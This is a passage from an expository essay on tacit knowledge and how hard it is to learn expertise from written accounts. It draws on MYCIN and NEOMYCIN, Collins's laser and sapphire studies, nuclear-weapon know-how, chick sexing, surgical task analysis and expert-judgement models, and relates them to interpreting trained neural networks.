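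The rule checks that the patient is over 17 only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, not because age is a reason to suspect this bacterium. This works only because the age condition comes before the one about alcohol. MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in order and asked questions as it went, so swapping two conditions could change the consultation, even though their order makes no difference in logic.

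The order of the earlier conditions amounts to a plan for diagnosis: establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then look for the particular bacterium. The doctors who wrote the rules followed this plan but saw no need to record it. MYCIN had no list of diseases arranged from general to specific, and no rule stating that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

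Some of the order in which MYCIN asked its questions had no medical meaning. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked whether the patient drank heavily, then whether the infection came from the hospital, then about throat and ear infections, and then whether a surgeon had removed the patient's spleen. Alcoholism and a missing spleen both point to *Diplococcus*, so a doctor who suspected it would have asked about them together. A student watching MYCIN couldn't have told which parts of its order came from medical judgement and which from the order in which the rules were entered.

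Even someone who worked out the plan would have struggled to explain it using only MYCIN's rules. Clancey observed that a strategy tied to particular diseases can be taught by examples but not explained.

### Rules without reasons

Clancey began to doubt the rules in his first months on the project. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that in April 1975 he wrote an essay about why one rule was so hard to understand. The rule is that a doctor shouldn't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight (seven in some of his papers). He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

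Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN didn't need this explanation to take tetracycline off the list of possible drugs when the patient was young enough.

A student needs the reason for a rule because it makes the rule easier to remember and because the rule is sometimes wrong. If a child has a dangerous infection and the only drug available discolours teeth, a doctor should still give it, but someone who knows only the rule would withhold it. Clancey's other example is a fungus that normally causes meningitis in people who have been to California's San Joaquin Valley. One year it appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried it there. To make sense of this, a doctor had to understand why a visit to the valley mattered, not just memorise the rules.

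How deep a reason should go depends on the learner. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and then into why molecules bind at all. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand. The explanation may not have to be true. Medical students had long pictured bacteria eating the glucose in spinal fluid to remember that low glucose there is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the sign.

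Good explanations can also reduce how much a student has to learn. Another MYCIN rule links a very low white blood cell count to the same three organisms as the steroid rule. In MYCIN the two rules are unrelated, and each has its own certainty factors. A doctor sees that both steroids and a low white count weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. Someone who understands this can partly reconstruct both rules and make a reasonable guess about other patients with weak immune systems.

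MYCIN stored a rule about protein in the spinal fluid as a table of certainty factors for four types of meningitis at five levels of protein. When Clancey's group asked an expert about the rule, the expert said that a level under 40 suggests a virus, and a level over 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The group pressed for something more general, and the expert said that low protein suggests a short-term illness and high protein a severe or long-lasting one, and finally that infection stimulates the production of protein. Each version loses some of the table's detail but is easier to learn than the one before.

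### What NEOMYCIN added

In 1980 Clancey and Reed Letsinger began working with Tim Beckett, a Stanford doctor known as a good teacher. They recorded his classes and found that much of his advice contained no medical terms. He told students to start with general questions before "zeroing in", to consider serious causes as well as common ones, and not to leave out the important possibilities "on top".

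*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) describes a new program that kept this kind of advice separate from the medical facts. It had a tree of diseases running from general to specific, and links showing which conditions cause which symptoms. Separate rules covered ordinary facts about the world, such as the one about children and alcohol. The diagnostic strategy was in metarules, which are rules about how to use the other rules. Under one metarule, if two suspected diseases differed in some feature, such as how long they last, the program asked a question to distinguish between them. By 1986 there were 75 metarules, none of which mentioned a particular disease or symptom.

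Stating a principle separately meant that it needed to appear only once. MYCIN's developers had written 40 pairs of rules to make the program give circumstantial evidence less weight when laboratory evidence was available. One rule in each pair was for patients with laboratory evidence and the other was for patients without it, but nobody had written down the principle behind the pairs.

NEOMYCIN also dealt with an earlier stage of diagnosis. Doctors who consulted MYCIN had already suspected meningitis and ordered a test of the spinal fluid. MYCIN had no rules for when to do either, and the 1979 evaluation couldn't reveal the omission because every case in it was a meningitis case with a finished summary. NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as headache or double vision and could consider causes other than infection. Its trigger rules suggested a disease from a few signs, such as meningitis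 from a stiff neck and a headache. GUIDON had rejected this kind of jump when the student made it.

Most of what Clancey and Letsinger added was not in MYCIN. Clancey says it took many hours with the original authors to figure out what their rules were for. Even then, physicians often couldn't explain why a rule they followed was correct, a difficulty psychologists have found in many kinds of experts. A neural network trained on data has no authors to consult. If researchers extracted accurate but unexplained rules from one, they would have to find the reasons elsewhere in the network or work them out themselves.

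Clancey thought MYCIN's rules left out intermediate steps because experts skip them to reach conclusions quickly, not simply because the doctors had written the rules badly. Students need those steps to make sense of new facts, but they would be slow at the bedside if they began every diagnosis from the biology of infection. The Stanford group had met a similar problem in DENDRAL, an earlier program for identifying molecules. Its rules predicted how a molecule would break apart in an instrument, but the group had to rewrite them before they could be used to work backwards from the pieces to the molecule. Rules that are correct and complete for one task can still need extensive work before anyone can use them for another, such as teaching.

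### Whether students learned from it

There is hardly any evidence that students learned from NEOMYCIN. In 1981 the group was preparing it for use with students and described empirical studies as a key part of the research. By 1986 Clancey was still developing the teaching programs based on it, and his review of the whole project reports no test of what students had learned. There seems to have been no later trial, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap either GUIDON or NEOMYCIN closed.

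The limited evidence comes from Beckett's classes. Clancey's group analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that the student followed the procedure Beckett had taught. That shows a student can use the procedure, but the best student in a class might have done well with any teacher, and this one learned it from a person rather than a machine. Clancey also noticed that knowing the procedure helped him ask sensible questions about cases even when he lacked the medical knowledge. For instance, he knew to consider the serious causes of a disease, though he didn't know what they were.

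Clancey later suspected that teaching students medical facts mattered more than teaching them the diagnostic procedure. He wrote that a medical student probably doesn't have to be told to narrow down a diagnosis but does have to be taught the types of fungal meningitis. On this view, the procedure is useful mainly because it shows how to organise facts, for example by sorting the causes of a disease into common and serious ones. The idea is plausible, and an experiment could have tested it by giving one group of students NEOMYCIN's metarules and another its disease tree.

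### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt the view of teaching behind the project. The engineers had been building new models of medicine together with the doctors, but the group had treated knowledge as a substance that could move from experts' heads into the program, and from the program into students. He compared the engineers in that view to priests who receive the word from above, write it down unchanged, and hand it to ordinary people as commandments. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

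He also stopped thinking of a rule's justification as the objective reason the rule is true. He came to see it as a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the previous version and what the new one was for. People can give many justifications for the same rule, and which of them matters depends on how they are using it. For the tetracycline rule, the chemistry of teeth matters to someone choosing between two drugs but hardly matters if only one drug would work.

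Clancey wrote that he should have started by taking MYCIN itself into the medical school. He would have shown students the cases it handled well, then challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and to explain why. They would have learned some medicine and where a model like MYCIN stops being reliable. He wanted them to ask who drew up a classification of diseases and when it might mislead.

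This sounds like a good way to teach as long as students can tell when the program is wrong. They could do that with MYCIN because their teachers knew at least as much as the program contained. If a model contained knowledge that no person has, an apparent mistake might be a discovery, and only an experiment or the patient's recovery would show which it was. Clancey's exercise also requires running the program on real cases, although the students wouldn't have to treat anybody on its advice.

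### XCON, Cyc and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

MYCIN's 450 rules covered a small part of medicine. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford laboratory produced both DENDRAL and MYCIN, used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts and into programs. Computers could apply rules faster every year, but people still had to find the rules by interviewing experts. Some researchers tried to avoid the interviews by having programs derive rules from examples, including databases of chess endgames. Others hired more people to write rules, as the XCON and Cyc projects did on a large scale.

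XCON, originally called R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX machines in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and decide where each part went. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, a typical system had about 90 components, and XCON added any that were missing from the order and drew diagrams of how they fitted together. DEC used it regularly from January 1980.

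The early version of XCON had about 750 rules, and DEC soon found that its own staff had to learn knowledge engineering to correct and extend them. By late 1983 the program had grown to roughly 3,300 rules. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year, largely because DEC kept introducing new products. That is about twelve changed rules every working day.

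By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98% and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture note. But the program also had the usual weaknesses of simple rule-based systems, the note adds, and DEC had to pay for an expensive rewrite to keep it working. As with MYCIN, the rules were hard to change for anyone who didn't know what the people who wrote them had intended. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) treats this as the same problem as teaching, since a new engineer modifying a rule needs the missing reasons just as a student does.

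Cyc was far more ambitious. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down common sense, such as the facts that people sleep at night, that a glass of water should stay upright, and that a dead person doesn't buy things. He thought expert systems broke down outside their narrow fields because they lacked this knowledge. Once Cyc had enough of it, the program was supposed to read ordinary text and learn the rest with much less help, which would end the bottleneck. In 1986, Lenat estimated that the job would take 350 person-years.

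The project took much longer, and Cyc never reached the point where it could learn mostly by itself. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu put the total after forty years at about 30 million assertions (facts and rules written in a formal language), 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn researchers' questions into searches of patient records. Lenat's company also made a mathematics game in which Cyc played a confused pupil and a child learned by correcting it. The game used Cyc's knowledge to teach, but its subject was sixth-grade arithmetic, which people already know how to explain.

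One reading of this record is that the method failed. MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals, XCON needed constant repair, and forty years of writing assertions didn't give Cyc common sense. Much of what people know seems hard to write down, and what they do write down goes out of date. Machine learning eventually got round the bottleneck by letting programs learn from data without anyone stating the rules.

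The other reading is that hand-written rules succeeded in narrow fields and failed only when people tried to make them cover everything. MYCIN did as well as specialists, and XCON paid for itself many times over. In a commentary on MYCIN's legacy, Wyatt credits it with helping to start a thriving commercial sector and notes that rule-based systems remained influential despite their drawbacks. The two readings are compatible, since the successes came from fields with clear limits, where experts could check every answer.

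XCON also succeeded because it was deployed. It saved DEC money by configuring real orders, and hardly anyone at the company had to learn its 6,200 rules.

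## Laser builders who could not work from published papers

GUIDON taught beginners, and a written account might work better for readers who already know the field. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, found a good test of this in the early 1970s, when experienced physicists were trying to copy a new Canadian laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that none of the people he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone.

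### The TEA laser

A gas laser runs electricity through a gas, whose molecules take up energy and give it off as light. In the late 1960s physicists tried to get more power by raising the pressure of the gas. But even at about 1% of atmospheric pressure, electricity tends to jump through a gas in a single spark instead of spreading evenly. Early in 1970, when nobody else had got much beyond half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. It used pulses of electricity too short for a spark to form, and sent them across the gas rather than along the beam, which kept the voltage manageable. This design is called a TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric".

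The laser was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and one early version used a plywood box. Someone who had already built the simplest type could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited his purpose because he could easily tell whether somebody had learned to build one by whether it worked.

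### What the papers left out

The first journal article appeared in June 1970, and about thirteen papers cited it every quarter after that. Several people tried to build the laser from written sources, including unpublished reports, and all failed. A laser that doesn't work scores nothing, so the papers alone closed none of the gap. Every laboratory that successfully copied the laser had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Physicists twice told Collins that they had failed after trying to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

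Secrecy is part of the explanation. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. University laboratories in Britain saw one another as rivals, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The authors could have published the details they withheld.

But visits to open and helpful laboratories often failed too, because the hosts didn't know which features of their laser mattered. An Origin physicist noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer (its tendency to resist changes in current), which people then thought unimportant. He noticed because of his experience, and a newcomer would have missed it.

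For one model of laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One laboratory found them impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations were correct, but a laboratory that didn't know how closely to follow them could lose perhaps six months and £2,000.

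Another British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work. They couldn't find out why, and they gave up. In a 1975 paper, Collins and R. G. Harrison described a builder who struggled to make a second laser even after making one that worked.

Collins admitted that he had picked a favourable example, since the field was so new that physicists hadn't learned its tricks in training. He also didn't claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. One later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins didn't yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work.

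### Measuring sapphire in Moscow and Glasgow

*The TEA Set* shows that contact helped but gives few details of what people learned from it. Collins later watched the process more closely in a dispute about sapphire. A group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported for about 20 years that sapphire has a very high quality factor, or Q, a measure of how slowly an object stops ringing after it is struck. This interested physicists designing mirrors for gravitational wave detectors. The Russians had measured Qs of up to 400 million, while nobody in the West had got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

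To measure the Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate, and records how quickly the vibration dies away. The measurement is difficult because energy leaks out through the thread, the clamp and any remaining air, which makes the Q look lower than it is.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes how a Glasgow University team learned to measure a high Q in sapphire. The team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back in June 1999, and after another week of long days the team measured a Q of over 100 million. One member later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

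Some of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow team had been in print since 1985. A diagram in a book by Braginsky's group showed the crystal hanging from a very short thread, but readers could easily take the drawing as schematic. The team had been using much longer threads, which are more likely to vibrate at the same frequency as the crystal and drain its energy.

The book also mentioned that a film of fat where the thread touches the crystal is important, and suggested pork fat. It didn't specify how much, and there are no good words for describing the amount. Too much grease lets the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased a silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists preferred to run it behind an ear, and found that only some of them had the right skin. Their notebooks contain entries such as "Fred-greased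 Russian thread".

The leader of the Glasgow team thought they had mainly learned patience. They had been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in one morning produced it, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result. He also saved time by using a poorer vacuum for all but the final runs.

The visits also gave the team a reason to persist. After their week in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian results were right, though they hadn't seen a high Q measured. Checkhov had left them a piece of sapphire, and they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. In many disputes such a reply would have ended trust, but the team still believed him because they had watched him work.

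Personal contact may not have been necessary, since in July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that they had independently reproduced the Russian results with a tungsten wire. Collins also thought papers could convey more than they do. He wanted authors to report how many months and attempts a measurement had first taken, and how many it still took, so that readers would know how long to keep trying.

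### Knowing more than we can tell

Collins's studies made "tacit knowledge" a familiar term in the sociology of science. Michael Polanyi, who was a physical chemist before he turned to philosophy, had summed up the idea by saying that we know more than we can tell. He pointed out that physics supplies a rule for staying on a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side should steer towards that side, along a curve of radius

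r = v² / (g × tan α)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and α is the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 6 degrees, the radius is about 24 metres. Cyclists steer roughly this way without knowing the rule. Someone who had memorised it would still fall off, because nobody can measure the angle and work out the curve in time.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had drawn a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing *that* something is true and knowing *how* to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments. One is that no list of truths would turn a stupid chess player into a clever one. Another is that if people had to consider the relevant facts before doing anything intelligently, they would have to consider further facts before considering those intelligently, and so on without end. The usual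 reply to this regress argument is that people can use a fact without stopping to consider it, as drivers do when they brake at a red light.

In Ryle's other example, which is harder to answer, a student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still can't see it. More facts won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference. Ryle concluded that a teacher can impart truths, but that procedures "can only be inculcated". His example shows at least that any written lesson depends on something the reader can already do.

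### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds by what prevents people from writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. The people who have it may want to keep it secret, not realise what a reader needs to be told, or not know that a detail matters. The inductance of the transformer and the length of the Russians' thread are both examples. This knowledge stops being tacit once somebody asks the right question or the science improves.

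Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how the human body and brain work. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Scientists can write down the rule for balancing and engineers can build a machine that follows it, but a person can't use the rule in that form and has to practise.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what a nod or eye contact means to drivers in that city. Taber, reviewing the book, explains that Collins sees individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. This knowledge is hard to write down because customs change and a list of past cases doesn't determine what to do in the next one. Collins had made a similar point in 1974 about the letter x in algebra. A list of every way people have ever used it would still not show a student how to use it next time.

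Most of the knowledge the laser builders and the Glasgow team lacked seems to have been relational, Collins's term for tacit knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Collins thought the two sapphire groups already shared the broad language of science, so Checkhov didn't have to teach it. The results are therefore more hopeful for written accounts than they first appear. Better papers could have covered much of the missing knowledge, though nobody knew in advance what to put in them.

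### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked it in *Knowing How* (2001). Their argument starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question, such as that the station kiosk sells them. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should be true if, for some way of swimming, Mary knows that she could swim that way.

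One objection is that people can learn this fact without learning to swim. An instructor might point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the fact only from watching, whereas someone who can swim knows it under what they call a practical mode of presentation.

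Many philosophers find this notion obscure or suspect that it is Ryle's know-how under another name. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Other critics object to relying on English grammar, since Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb can't introduce a fact.

The outcome of this debate matters less for teaching than it might seem. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a skill consists of knowing facts, it doesn't follow that someone can acquire it by reading those facts. The beginner at the pool has heard the fact but lacks the practical grasp of it. Their view does make it harder to assume that something can't be taught through text just because people call it a skill.

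The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain practical modes of presentation by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations that a particular machine can already carry out. If human skills are similar, written instructions should work when they break a task into steps the reader can already perform. "Fold in the egg whites" is enough for an experienced cook, but a beginner needs someone to show them how.

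### Whether people could forget how to build nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) that nuclear weapon designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as published information. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person and disappears if nobody practises it. After a break of perhaps two generations, they argue, a country that wanted the bomb would in a sense have to reinvent it. They therefore dispute the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the knowledge is in print.

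Their first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Scientists understood most of the nuclear physics by the time it opened in 1943, and some expected the rest to be easy. The original plan was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, mainly because the practical problems were much harder than the physicists had expected.

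MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models were approximations, and that knowing when to trust one took judgement. They had learned that judgement from senior colleagues and from nuclear tests. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not.

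Their last piece of evidence is how the bomb spread. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb, but they still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though its team included people who had worked at Los Alamos. In the 1970s and 1980s Iraq bought a lot of equipment and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it was short of skilled people and had no bomb by 1991.

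MacKenzie and Spinardi discuss a good deal of evidence against their own argument:

- Every country that followed the United States seems to have succeeded with its first test, and most had little contact with earlier designers.
- These countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so the years they took don't show how hard the design was.
- What the Los Alamos physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.
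- The designers had an interest in stressing judgement, since it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. (However, those who supported a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered.)
- Three of the four countries that went on to develop hydrogen bombs after the United States made that step faster than the Americans had.

A secret American exercise in the 1960s also seems to count against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. Their success suggests that competent outsiders can make a lot of progress on paper. But they didn't have to build anything, and many of the difficulties at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union had arisen in manufacturing.

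MacKenzie and Spinardi show that a detailed description doesn't make the work quick, but not that it is useless. The Soviet scientists had to repeat the American calculations and experiments, but because they knew the design worked, they didn't have to pursue as many alternatives. The Glasgow team persisted because they believed the Russian result. If researchers found a discovery in a network but couldn't fully explain it, knowing that it was real might still save other people years of searching.

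### What could be tacit in a recorded network

Unlike a laser, a trained network can be copied entirely from files. Anyone with the weights and the code can run an identical network straight away, whereas the British group could not get their copied laser to work. A network's knowledge is therefore already explicit for another computer and tacit only for people, and Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge help to show why.

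A network could hold relational tacit knowledge even though its record is complete. Leaving aside the worry that a model might hide something deliberately, nobody is withholding any weights. But researchers are often like the visitor looking at the laser's transformer, able to see every part without knowing which ones matter. Better interpretability methods could solve this, just as better physics eventually explains which parts of an apparatus are important.

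In a machine, the nearest thing to somatic tacit knowledge is a skill that depends on doing millions of multiplications in a moment. The weights, like the bicycle formula, are correct but useless to a learner who can't calculate fast enough. Finding out which weights matter would not help if nearly all of them do. A person could learn such a skill only from a much shorter version of the calculation, or by practising until their own brain found another way to do it.

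Collective tacit knowledge, which depends on understanding a society, is a harder case. A chess network needs little of it, because it can play well without understanding any society. Collins thought this kind of knowledge separates people from machines, and MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise call tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Language models have since learned a great deal of it from people's writing, though a recorded model holds only a snapshot of customs that keep changing. It is probably the least serious barrier to people learning from a machine, since they already live in the society the model learned from.

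Learners may also lack the basic steps that an explanation takes for granted, as Ryle's student did, or give up too early because they don't know how hard the skill is. The researcher who takes a network apart and writes the explanation may not be able to do what the network does, like the go-betweens who had all the particulars of the laser but had never built one. But the researcher can run the network repeatedly in a closed laboratory, changing one thing at a time.

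Running a network in this way is something like visiting Moscow, but Checkhov also helped the Glasgow team by watching them work and suggesting changes. A network trained only to play chess or classify images doesn't detect what a learner is doing wrong. Human experts can often correct a learner even when they can't explain their own judgement, which is how people have learned to tell male chicks from female ones.

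## Experts who cannot say how they judge

Experts can fail to explain their judgement in three ways. Some have nothing to say, because they just see the answer. Some give a false account. Others give a true account that leaves out much of what a learner needs. The last two failures are harder to notice, because a false or incomplete account can seem good until somebody tests it.

### Telling male chicks from female ones

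Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb doesn't appear until about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s people in Japan found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day, by looking at a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

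Chick sexers learned the job by practising on live birds while an expert checked their answers. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals, who estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy. They took two to six years to reach their best, sexing about a million birds a year. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for.

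Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studies how people recognise objects, had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out how male and female chicks differ from a set of published pictures. He and Shiffrar took the 18 pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already had a similar rule, calling males "round" and females "pointy", but those words don't help someone who doesn't know which part of the picture they describe.

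The psychologists put the location and the rule on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Students and academic staff with no experience judged the 18 pictures, read the sheet, and judged them again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Another group took the test twice without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

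The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards.

With the professionals' score in place of the machine's, the novices closed 204% of the gap. But the pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and the professionals weren't used to working from pictures, so the result doesn't show that a minute of reading is worth more than twenty years of practice. In one picture, a hollow bump seemed to bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. With a live chick, an unsure sexer can vary the pressure on the bump until its shape becomes clearer. Photographs also don't test handling, which means holding a chick a few hours old, clearing its droppings, and opening the vent quickly enough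 not to injure it. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals on the job.

The psychologists had also worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule works on new pictures. The rule should do better on ordinary chicks, because the common types are easier. The psychologists weighted each picture by how often its type occurs and estimated that the novices would get about 90% right.

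That accuracy would still be far too low for a hatchery. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer with 90% accuracy would have owed the hatchery $26 after 1,000 chicks. At 98% they would have earned $2.80, and at 99.4%, the professionals' average best, $7.84. Much of a sexer's training went into the rare types, for which the simple rule fails. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of these types, with the important features marked, could shorten this part of the training too.

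### What surgeons leave out

Carlson could point to the right place when asked. *Cognitive task analysis* is a more systematic way of asking. An interviewer takes an expert through a task, often with a recording of the expert doing it, and asks what they were deciding at each point and what would have made them act differently. Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and their colleagues at the University of Southern California used it to measure how much surgeons leave out when they teach.

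*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) studied three surgeons with a reputation as outstanding teachers. The researchers filmed them teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, and told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they let the surgeons describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. Sullivan then interviewed each surgeon. From the interviews the team listed 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and checked how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

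| Surgeon | Steps where they said what to do | Steps where they said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions in a colonoscopy included how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm and whether the patient was tolerating the procedure. Even the most thorough teacher left out more than half of these decisions. What the surgeons said was presumably true, but a resident couldn't have done the procedure from their words alone.

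The list came from the same three surgeons, so the percentages compare what they volunteered with what they could say when asked. It leaves out anything that none of them could put into words. But it also includes steps, such as getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, that a surgeon might not mention because residents already know them.

A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), looked at how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, in which a doctor cuts an opening in the neck so that a patient can breathe. Three surgeons taught the procedure on film, and the researchers interviewed three others to draw up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to do an action only 13% of the time.

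In the interviews, the average surgeon described 20 of the 46 steps without help and 31 with prompting. Prompting thus brought out 11 of the 26 steps first left out, or 42%. The other 15 were presumably on the list because another surgeon had mentioned them, which is a good reason to interview several people. Sullivan and colleagues say that two to five experts are enough for a valid analysis in other fields, but that nobody knew whether this was true of surgery.

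Sullivan and colleagues say experts omit steps because a practised skill becomes automatic and they lose conscious access to its steps. That may be true of the steps that surgeons didn't describe even when prompted. But the steps they could describe as soon as they were asked were closer to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, like the details that laser builders hadn't realised a visitor needed, or the doctors' unwritten plan behind MYCIN's rules.

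The fuller accounts seem to help learners. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned more from a course based on cognitive task analysis. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis of such courses that found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, which is large for a teaching method. But a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of concentrated expertise.

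### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

Researchers can also ignore how experts explain their judgements and work only from the judgements. In *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality). They saw only the patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality test, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or neurotic (an older term for disorders such as severe anxiety).

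Goldberg then fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, choosing weights for the 11 scales that brought the weighted total as close as possible to those ratings. Goldberg did not use the true diagnoses to fit the formulas, but 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologists they came from. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists.

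The difference is small, but it held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists 72% of the time. But in one of the seven groups of patients, the psychologists were clearly better on average.

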